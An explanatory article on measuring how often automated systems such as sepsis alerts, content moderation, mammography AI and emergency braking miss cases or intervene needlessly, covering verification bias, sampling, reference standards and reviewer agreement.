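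Records of individual drives would help researchers most. They could use the time and place of each drive to look up the weather and daylight, then compare Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) with manual driving on the same road in similar conditions. For each takeover, they would still have to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

Regulators also have evidence besides these ratios. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested the system, analysed data from cars driven in Europe, and collected its own data. So weaknesses in the published ratios don't show that the approval was a mistake. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

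### Sepsis patients whose alerts staff confirmed quickly

In hospitals, clinicians' choices can distort the comparison. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) scans patient records at five Johns Hopkins hospitals for signs of sepsis. A clinician can open an alert, read the reasons for it and enter whether the patient has sepsis. A 2022 study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

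The study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that summarises the results, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%. The review adds that other factors could still explain some of this difference, because nobody had randomised how clinicians responded.

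TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the study compared two responses to an alert and had no group of similar patients without one. Even if prompt confirmation does save lives, that would not quite show that the alert does. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly, and might have ordered them just as soon without the alert.

The patients may also differ. At the same hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to treat, and more of them might die however fast the doctor responds. The opposite bias is also possible, since staff may confirm an alert at once when a patient is obviously close to death.

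An invented example illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose the alert has no effect. Of 1,000 sepsis patients with clear symptoms, 12% die, and of 1,000 with unclear symptoms, 20% die. Staff promptly confirm alerts for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second.

| Invented example | Clear symptoms | Unclear symptoms | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert promptly confirmed | 800 | 400 | 176 | 14.7% |
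| Alert not promptly confirmed | 200 | 600 | 144 | 18.0% |

The difference is 3.3 percentage points, as large as the one in the real study, even though the alert saved nobody. The study's researchers adjusted for differences they could find in the records, which would have removed a bias this simple, but they could not adjust for anything unrecorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looked unwell.

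Staffing is another possible explanation. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose alerts waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their chances with or without the alert. There is some evidence for this, as clinicians at these hospitals were less likely to assess an alert promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss a correct one in the evening or at night.

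The researchers called the result an association. Roy Adams, a co-author who specialises in causal inference, told Freethink that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The result is medically plausible, because patients with a promptly confirmed alert got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner, and earlier antibiotics generally improve survival in sepsis. But the 1.85-hour difference comes from the same kind of comparison, so it may also partly reflect doctors who would have acted fast anyway.

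Others who cite the work can leave out the caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a "prospective multisite trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". The study was prospective and covered several hospitals, but a reader who sees "trial" next to a fall in deaths may well assume it was randomized.

Clinicians at these hospitals also entered an assessment for 89% of the patients who had an alert, a figure that is easier to interpret. That rate is very high for this kind of software, but it doesn't show that any patient lived longer.

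### Removals and the posts left up

Social media platforms publish their successes in much larger numbers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report regularly on how they moderate content. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of rule-breaking content in the first half of 2025. Social Media Today, a trade publication, put its total for the second half at 112 million. Drecksler (2026) puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at about 104 million.

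The fourfold jump is hard to interpret. TikTok's EU audience grew only from 169 million to 189 million users over roughly this period. Perhaps people posted far more harmful content, or TikTok's software got much better at finding it. The software may also have started removing more harmless posts. The jump came just as platforms moved to a new EU reporting template, so part of it may be a change in what TikTok counts.

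Dividing the number of removals by the number of uploads helps only a little. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads. That would be an excellent result if 0.5% of uploads broke the rules, but a poor one if 5% did. An evaluator needs to divide by the number of harmful posts, including those that are still up.

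Platforms also like to publish a proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that they took down before any user reported it. Social Media Today gives TikTok's rate as 96.3% in its first report under an EU code of conduct on hate speech. For South Africa, ITWeb reports a rate of 99.9% in late 2025. It is easy to read such a figure as the share of harmful posts that the platform catches, but the calculation includes only posts that the platform removed:

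proactive rate = removals before a user report ÷ all removals.

Suppose users upload 10,000 harmful posts. The platform finds and removes 960 of them itself, removes another 40 after users report them, and leaves 9,000 up. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that it found before users reported them, is 96%, even though it left 90% of the harmful posts up. If users stopped reporting posts, the 40 would stay up too, and the proactive rate would rise to 100%.

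It is still reasonable to publish the rate, because users can report a post only after seeing it, so a platform that waits for reports will always be late. TikTok also removed 98.4% of the South African videos within 24 hours of posting, according to ITWeb. But a post can reach many people in a day, and people may have seen a post that was removed "before a user reported it". The number of views before removal would better measure the harm prevented.

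The Digital Services Act also created a public Transparency Database, where platforms have to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision that affects a user, including what they acted on, why, and whether they used automation. The database now uses the same categories as the new reports. The European Commission says this makes the information more consistent, and that anyone can now easily compare the volume of decisions across platforms on subjects such as scams or the protection of minors.

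Comparing the database with a platform's report can show whether the platform's two accounts of its removals agree. But a post that the platform wrongly left alone has no statement of reasons, so even a perfect match would provide no information about missed cases. Comparing removal volumes across platforms has the same weakness. A platform could remove more scams than its rivals because it is better at finding them or because it has more of them.

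### High precision with most cases missed

The new reports, first due in early 2026, have fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave something alone. These figures are better than a count of removals, but a platform can score very well on accuracy and precision while missing most of what it should catch.

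The invented hospital from earlier, with its 10,000 patients, shows how. Suppose it raises the alert threshold so that the system flags only the 41 most obvious cases, and 40 of them are correct. The last row is for a system that never raises an alert at all:

| Invented hospital | Correct alerts | Needless alerts | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 180 | 820 | 120 | 18% | 60% | 90.6% |
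| Higher threshold | 40 | 1 | 260 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 97.4% |
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | 300 | none | 0% | 97% |

Precision rises from 18% to 97.6%, but the system now misses 260 of the 300 patients who deteriorate. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most patients never deteriorate. A system that never raised an alert would be correct for 97% of patients, more than six percentage points better than the original alert. Similarly, a moderation system that removed nothing would look very accurate because most posts on a social media platform are harmless.

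TikTok's precision happens to be the same as the higher threshold's. In its report for the second half of 2025, as quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok said its automated systems had handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, "with 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions being confirmed as correct". That would be about 105 million automated removals, roughly 102.5 million of them correct and 2.5 million mistaken.

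These figures are compatible with almost any number of missed cases. With the same 97.6% precision, the recall of TikTok's systems would be about 91% if they missed 10 million posts that they should have removed, and about 9% if they missed a billion.

Even as a measure of precision, the figure depends on how TikTok confirms that a removal was correct. If TikTok had a random sample of removals checked by people who did not know what the software had decided, 97.6% would be strong evidence. If it counted every removal that nobody successfully appealed, the figure would partly measure how often people appeal. Appeals uncover many mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. A removal is also "correct" whenever the post broke TikTok's rules,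 even if removing it prevented no harm.

TikTok has a reasonable argument for concentrating on precision. It said in its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* that it was working to make its automated systems more precise, so that they would take down more violating content with fewer incorrect removals. When software makes a hundred million removals with no human review, a one-percentage-point drop in precision means another million wrongful removals.

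Recall would be the most useful figure for evaluating missed cases, but it is the hardest to report accurately. A platform can estimate precision by checking some of the removed posts it has on file. To estimate recall, it also has to estimate how many harmful posts it left up, which requires checking a random sample of the posts it didn't remove. If it counts only the missed posts that users reported, it will overestimate recall because it leaves out the ones nobody reported.

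## Finding the cases the AI missed

To learn how many cases a system missed, an evaluator has to check cases where it did nothing. Most organisations look mainly at the cases it flagged, because staff have to deal with those anyway.

In the invented hospital, 180 of the 1,000 alerts were correct, and the system missed another 120 patients who deteriorated. Suppose the hospital reviews every alert but reviews the other 9,000 stays only when a doctor or relative complains, and finds 20 of the 120 missed cases that way. It would calculate a sensitivity of 180 out of 200, or 90%, when the real figure is 60%.

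If people check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones, they find a larger share of the system's successes than of its misses and overestimate its sensitivity. Statisticians call this verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example from cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and most of them get a biopsy. Few of the 400 with a normal scan do. The last column is an estimate for the whole group, including patients who had no biopsy.

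| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The last column uses a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that their method applies the proportion of checked patients who had the disease to the patients nobody checked. Two-thirds of biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 among all 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

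In general,

sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that needed an intervention. The method also works with more than two groups. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* extends it to a breast cancer test that can come back positive, negative or "suspect".

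The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers that biopsies found after normal scans. It would be 69% if the biopsies had found three and 45% if they had found eight. The simulation study that gives this example concluded that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as those who did not. That is doubtful here, because someone who has a biopsy despite a normal scan probably has another reason to worry, such as a lump. If so, cancer is more common among those 40 patients than among the other 360, and the correction overestimates the number of misses.

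Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that unchecked patients can be very different from checked ones. They trained three AI models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the invasive test, but only 0.38 to 0.48 among those who did not.

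The two results aren't directly comparable, because the outcome was a stent or bypass operation within 10 days for tested patients and a serious cardiac event within 30 days for untested patients. But a score below 0.5 means the models tended to rank untested patients in the wrong order. Schubert and colleagues think this happens because doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and the models learn that pattern.

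In their simulations, reweighting the tested patients prevented the reversal when the weights accounted for everything that had influenced the decision to test, but not when they used only the information available to the model. Real hospitals seldom have a record of everything that influenced a doctor's decision.

### Sampling the unflagged cases at random

A random sample avoids this problem because the choice of patients to check doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Suppose the invented hospital picks 900 of its 9,000 unflagged stays at random, and reviewers reading the charts find 12 patients who deteriorated. That is 1.33% of the sample, which implies about 120 missed cases among all 9,000. The estimated sensitivity is 180 ÷ (180 + 120), or 60%.

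With only 12 missed cases in the sample, chance strongly affects the sensitivity estimate. Its 95% range is roughly 46% to 74%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether its system catches nearly three-quarters of these patients or fewer than half. The first 900 reviews already take 300 hours if each one takes 20 minutes, and halving the width of the range would take about four times as many reviews.

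The hospital can do better with the same 900 reviews if it uses the system's risk scores. Missed patients probably have higher scores than most other unflagged patients. So the hospital could use stratified sampling, dividing the unflagged stays into two groups by score and reviewing a larger share of the higher-scoring group.

| Invented example | Stays | Reviewed | Missed cases found | Estimated missed cases |
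|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores below the threshold | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| All other unflagged stays | 8,000 | 400 | 1 | 20 |

Each missed case in the first group stands for two, and the one in the second group stands for 20. The total is still 120, but the 95% range narrows to about 51–69%.

That range is a little optimistic because a sixth of the estimated misses come from a single patient. If the reviewers had found no missed cases in the second group, the estimated sensitivity would have been 64%, and if they had found three, 53%. The second group is still worth reviewing, even though 400 reviews turned up only one case. It contains the patients whom the system confidently and wrongly rated as safe, and no other part of the sample would reveal them.

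### When the reviewers are wrong

All of this assumes that the reviewers can tell who needed an intervention. Their method for deciding is called the reference standard, and small errors in it can greatly distort the estimates when missed cases are rare. Suppose the reviewers of the simple random sample wrongly classify 1% of the patients who did not deteriorate as missed cases. The sample of 900 has about 888 such patients, so the reviewers would add about nine false misses to the 12 real ones. The hospital would then estimate about 210 missed cases instead of 120, and a sensitivity of 46% instead of 60%.

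A second reviewer could recheck those 21 patients in a day and would probably remove most of the false misses. Real cases that the reviewers overlook are harder to recover. If they overlook four of the 12, the estimated sensitivity rises to 69%, and finding those four would mean rereading nearly 900 charts.

With sepsis, even experts who make no mistakes can disagree, because there are several official definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits:

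| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The broadest definition covered more than twice as many cases as the strictest. A hospital that reports how many cases its software missed therefore has to say which definition it used, and two hospitals that used different definitions can't compare their figures.

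A definition can also leave out the most important misses. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which counted patients as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given them antibiotics. They point out that this excludes untreated sepsis. If both the software and the staff missed a patient's sepsis, it doesn't count as a missed case, even though an alert might have helped that patient.

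### Outcomes for every patient

Despite these weaknesses, a definition that a computer can apply to medical records has the big advantage that the hospital can use it on every patient, flagged or not, and doesn't need a sample.

Researchers at the University of Michigan counted the cases missed by the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in a study published in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert on 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Someone who reviewed only the alerts would have found 843 correct ones and might have thought the model was useful.

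Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, well below what Epic had reported. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Other hospitals got similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

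Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second version did better at every site and every threshold, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92.

Wong and colleagues had set each site's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%, but that figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The model's scores are unreliable in that hour if the results of a standard blood count have not come back, so the team followed Epic's advice and excluded these patients. They made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site, and got no reliable warning from the software. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to between 42% and 54%. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a warning should include them.

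*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The software logged its scores without showing them to clinicians, so its alerts could not change anyone's treatment. It caught 62% of the 1,049 sepsis cases and missed about 400.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the result depends on which scores an evaluator uses. The usual method takes one score for each patient. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. That gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then tested at each hour of the stay whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62.

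Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased in the model's favour. It uses knowledge of when sepsis began, which no clinician has at the time, and it ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier in their stay. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on the length of the time windows. The usual method is still more natural for counting the patients the system missed altogether.

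They also simulated a common way of reducing alarms, in which the software sends no more alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then blocks the correct alert. A hospital that mutes repeat alerts should therefore count missed cases with the muting switched on.

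### Waiting for missed cases to appear

Some conditions can't be found in a patient's records at the time. If a radiologist or an AI system overlooks a small tumour, the chart will record the scan as normal, so checking a random sample of charts won't reveal the miss. The evaluator has to wait until the tumour causes symptoms.

Breast screening programmes look for missed cases by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Sensitivity is then the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number found at screening or between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this measure in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Sensitivity was 80.5% when radiologists used AI and 73.8% when two radiologists read the scans without it. Interval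 cancers were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

For every 100 interval cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 282 cancers. The corresponding figures in the AI group were 88 interval cancers and about 363 found at screening. So screening with AI found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared before the next screening. Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found more cancers, and much less because fewer appeared afterward.

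Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped those women. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better guide to how many urgent cases each method missed than sensitivity is. It is still imperfect, since some of these tumours will have started growing only after the scan.

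Follow-up is slow. By the time the interval cancers have appeared, the hospital may be using a newer version of the software.

### Sampling what people view

Social media platforms can look for missed posts straight away, because the posts are still up. The recall figures in the new EU reports depend on this search. But a random sample of posts would be mostly posts that hardly anyone saw, so the large platforms sample views instead.

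Meta has reviewers label a sample of what people saw on Facebook or Instagram to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that were of content breaking a particular rule. YouTube's violative view rate applies the same idea to videos. Facebook's first prevalence figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. YouTube's rate for the following quarter, across all its rules, was 0.16% to 0.18%.

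These measures improve on a count of removals because they cover posts that nobody reported and give much more weight to a missed post that a million people saw than to one that ten people saw.

Random samples of views must be large because violations are so rare. At a true rate of 0.17%, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 17 violations, and the 95% range would run from about 0.10% to 0.27%. Getting within 0.01 percentage points of the true rate would take about 650,000 views, though a platform could use fewer if it sampled more heavily from posts that its software flags as suspicious. Reviewer errors matter even more here than in the hospital. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless view in a thousand as a violation, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.2%.

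Prevalence doesn't measure recall, either. Suppose that without moderation, 1% of views on one platform would be harmful, and its software prevents 90% of them. On a second platform, only 0.1% would be harmful, and its software prevents none. Both platforms will report a prevalence of 0.1%. Prevalence measures how much harmful content users see, which may be what a regulator most wants to know, but not how much the software kept them from seeing. It will also fall if a platform relaxes its rules, even if users see the same posts, because those rules define what counts as a violation.

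### Posts that people dispute

Outsiders can challenge a platform's decisions, even though they can't draw a random sample of its views. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, decides whether a platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of such challenges. The centre reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and overturned 1,006 of them, or 70%. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

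The 70% figure covers only disputed decisions, so the platforms' overall error rate on these decisions could be much lower. A post reaches the centre only if someone sees it, reports it, learns that the platform has left it up, and thinks the case is worth pursuing. People are more likely to do all this for a clear violation. Suppose a platform leaves up 100,000 reported posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. If people dispute 700 of those 1,000 and 300 of the other 99,000, the centre will overturn 70% of the disputed decisions, even though the platform was right 99% of the time.

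The people who submit disputes aren't typical users either. The centre reviewed about 2,100 decisions to leave content up, on all subjects, and three campaign groups that focus on hate speech disputed more than 1,000 of them. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions that a Slovak group disputed, compared with 64% for a Polish group and 67% for a Belgian one. Some of that gap may come from differences in how well the platforms moderate each language, and some from how each group chose its cases. The same problem affects the comparison between platforms.

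The disputes are still useful because they prove that at least 1,006 missed cases existed and show what some of them had in common. Most of the Slovak group's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. An evaluator therefore has good reason to take a separate random sample of posts in Slovak, since a sample of all European posts might include too few of them to reveal a problem.

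### Staging the need

On the road, an evaluator can't easily sample the moments when a car should have braked and didn't, because most leave no record unless there is a crash. Testers can instead stage situations where a car should brake and see whether it does. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes tests in which four cars drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road at walking pace. The tests took place at night without street lighting, and the cars used low-beam headlights. The testers timed the dummy so that it would be hit unless the car braked. The driver lifted off the accelerator after a warning but never braked or steered.

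In 2019, AAA had run the same test on older versions of the same models. They hit the dummy in all 16 runs and never issued a warning. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. AAA then repeated the test with the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear:

| Car | Collisions avoided, ordinary clothing | Collisions avoided, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
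| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The total hardly changed, but the Honda gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs with high-visibility clothing. An average across all four cars would hide a serious danger to road workers.

Even here, the number of misses depends on what counts as one. In three of the eight night-time collisions with a dummy in ordinary clothing, the car did nothing. In the other five, it braked too late or too little to avoid the dummy, though it slowed before impact, in one case to 7 mph. Only the first three are misses by this report's definition, because the car intervened in the others. Someone who cares about whether the pedestrian gets hit would count all eight as failures.

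Staged tests can also reveal misses that don't lead to a crash. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its automatic emergency brakes. It avoided the dummy in three of them, by 14 to 22 centimetres, because the car slows down when the driver lifts off the accelerator. On a public road, those three runs would not have appeared in crash counts.

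Five runs are too few to show that a car is reliable, because a car that fails 30% of the time would still pass all five about one time in six. The tests also covered only one kind of crossing, at one speed, on a flat, dry surface. They didn't measure how often drivers meet that situation, so a regulator would need crash data to find out.

Testers also have to think of the right situation in advance. AAA tried high-visibility clothing because research by an insurance industry institute had suggested that it could make pedestrians harder for these systems to detect. If AAA had only repeated its 2019 test, the Honda would have appeared to improve from no successes to two in five.

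## Finding interventions that were not needed

Suppose a car slows to turn into a driveway, and the automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the car behind activates. Without AEB, the first car might have cleared the road a second later, or the driver behind might have braked. Once the AEB has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Needless interventions are still easier to look for than missed cases, because the system can log everything it does. The invented hospital has only 1,000 alerts to check, compared with 9,000 stays without an alert. The hard part is deciding which alerts were needless.

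### Needed, early or false

Reviewers usually can't know what would have happened without an intervention, so they ask questions they can answer from a recording. Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016) did this for warnings and automatic braking on American trucks in *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*. They treated an activation as needed if it came around the time of a crash, a near-crash or a conflict in which the driver had to brake or steer. They called it "advisory" if the system was tracking a real object but the driver didn't have to react yet. They counted it as false if the system was tracking something irrelevant, such as an overhead sign or a vehicle in another lane.

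Braking that was needed in this sense did not necessarily prevent a crash. In many of the events that were not false, the driver was already braking when the event began, and some of these drivers would have avoided a crash on their own. Early braking can also look unnecessary when it was useful. If a system slows the truck before a situation becomes dangerous, the danger may never develop, and reviewers will then see no conflict and conclude that the driver had no need to react.

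Reviewers also have to know what the system was reacting to. Betschinske and Peters warn that if the scene looks dangerous for another reason, a reviewer who sees only the traffic may approve of braking for a "ghost" object that doesn't exist.

Even with written rules, two reviewers may judge the same event differently, so an evaluator should measure how often they agree. A simple percentage can mislead. If two people each call 90% of brakings needed, and choose them at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

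α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual standard, an alpha above 0.80 is strong and 0.67 to 0.80 is acceptable.

Betschinske and Peters asked three people with a background in automotive engineering to watch replays of 204 simulated braking events and rate, on a five-point scale, whether each braking was correct. All three gave the same answer for 73% of events, and alpha was 0.70. The reviewers then saw the automatic rule's verdict and said whether they agreed with it. All three gave the same answer for 76% of events, but alpha was only 0.12. They strongly agreed with the rule in most cases, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement among them.

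The reviewers found it easier to agree that a braking event was pointless than that it was necessary. At least one reviewer was neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36 events that the rule classified as correct, compared with 15 of the 168 that it classified as false. The reviewers had seen the rule's classification before answering, so their independent views may have differed more.

### What video showed about 264 truck brakings

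The truck study shows what a full review can find, although it tested an early generation of systems. Between 2013 and 2015, 169 drivers at seven companies drove 150 trucks on their normal routes while cameras filmed the road and the driver's face. The trucks covered more than 3 million miles, and their systems produced about 885,000 warnings and braking events. Reviewers examined 6,000 of these, including all 264 automatic emergency braking (AEB) events.

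Nine of the 264 (3.4%) were false, but the rate differed greatly between the two suppliers, which Grove and colleagues call Company A and Company B. The needed and early counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| AEB events | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 234 | 30 |
| Needed | 73 (31%) | 18 (60%) |
| Early | 160 (68%) | 4 (13%) |
| False | 1 (0.4%) | 8 (27%) |
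| Hours of driving | 38,605 | 11,758 |
| Needed per 10,000 hours | 19 | 15 |
| Early per 10,000 hours | 41 | 3 |
| False per 10,000 hours | 0.3 | 7 |

Company B's system looks better when judged by the share of brakings that were needed, but much worse when judged by the share that were false. This is because the two systems braked for real conflicts at about the same hourly rate, but Company A's also braked early far more often, which lowered its share of needed brakings. A fleet manager who saw only the percentages might think that Company A's system was worse at spotting danger.

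Company B had only 30 events, so its false share is uncertain, with a 95% range of 14% to 44%. One driver accounted for 64 of Company A's 234 brakings, so the 68% may partly reflect that person's driving. Early activations mostly followed something the truck driver had done, such as changing lanes or following too closely.

Whether early braking is a fault is a matter of judgement. In *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues caution that "advisory" does not mean inappropriate, but they also ask whether a less urgent type of activation would have helped the driver more in these cases.

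The false brakings were mild. Company B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average, and the vehicles lost about 3 mph, compared with average losses of 6 to 11 mph in the needed and early brakings. In four of the nine false events the driver was also braking, so the system didn't cause all of the speed loss.

Warnings about stationary objects were much less accurate. The reviewers checked 227 from each supplier and judged 98% of Company A's and 97% of Company B's to be false. None of the 454 came before a real conflict. Overpasses, overhead signs and guardrails on curves were common causes. At the time, these warnings only made a noise and lit up a display, because the trucks' AEB did not brake for stopped objects. Svenson and colleagues note that newer systems can brake for them, so mistaking an overpass for an obstacle could now slow the truck.

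NHTSA, the US regulator, has since sponsored a second field study with newer trucks. Svenson (2025), in *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research*, lists 117 trucks, 1.9 million miles and about 237,000 forward warnings and brakings, but does not report how many were valid. Until those results are published, we can't assume that the old false rates apply to current trucks, or that engineers have solved the problem.

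### Reviewing decisions before the brakes are connected

Reviewers can get a better idea of what would have happened without an intervention if the system runs silently, logging its decisions without braking. If the system would have braked, the driver did nothing, and the vehicles passed each other safely, braking would not have been needed to prevent a collision. If the driver braked, reviewers still can't be sure whether the vehicles would have collided otherwise.

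Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* that the carmaker Li Auto ran a new automatic emergency braking (AEB) model silently for the first 10 million km. The company's experts reviewed every logged trigger and independently double-checked it. They found more than 100 valid triggers for each false one.

That is a precision above 99%, and reviewing every trigger is a strong method. But the ratio depends heavily on what counts as valid. Company A's truck system scored 233 to 1 if early brakings count as valid, but made more than two unneeded brakings for each needed one if they don't. Wang and colleagues note that people who label such events have different tolerances for risk, which makes labels unreliable near the point where braking becomes justified. They also give the ratio without the number of triggers, so a reader can't tell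 how much chance may have affected it.

### Detecting false braking from logs

Human review of video is slow, and many vehicles record no video. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, tried to identify false braking from sensor and pedal data alone. In 3,160 recordings made on 20 London buses between December 2023 and May 2026, they found 123 AEB events that met their criteria for speed and deceleration.

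Their method calls an event false if either of two conditions holds. One is that the bus still had plenty of time. Time to collision is, in its simplest form, the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and the braking counts as false if that time exceeds

max(1.4 seconds, v ÷ 6),

where v is the speed of the bus in metres per second. At 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.7 seconds. The other condition is that the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's action.

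The method flagged 63 of the 123 events, or 51%. Each condition alone accounted for 21, and both held in the remaining 21.

Both conditions can give the wrong answer. A driver who is looking away may not brake within 1.2 seconds, and AEB is meant to help such drivers. Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster (2025), who studied truck drivers during emergency braking, suggest that drivers who don't brake may instead have judged the situation not critical enough. Pedal data alone can't distinguish a driver who was looking away from one who saw no need to brake.

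The method can also count braking as correct when it was not needed. In 60 events, the radar had no target ahead of the bus. Gong and Wang could not calculate a time to collision for these, so they judged them only by what the driver did, and counted 43 as correct. Some of those drivers may have been braking for a bus stop.

The share of events counted as false depends heavily on these choices. If the time limit were the only test, 42 of the 123 events (34%) would be false. If every event without a radar target also counted as false, the total would be 106 (86%). Video could narrow that range, but Gong and Wang had video of only one event, and it showed a real threat. They recommend using the method to pick out events for experts to review, and it seems well suited to that. For example, a single bus produced 37 of the 123 events and 27 of the 63 flagged ones, so its sensors and route are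 worth inspecting.

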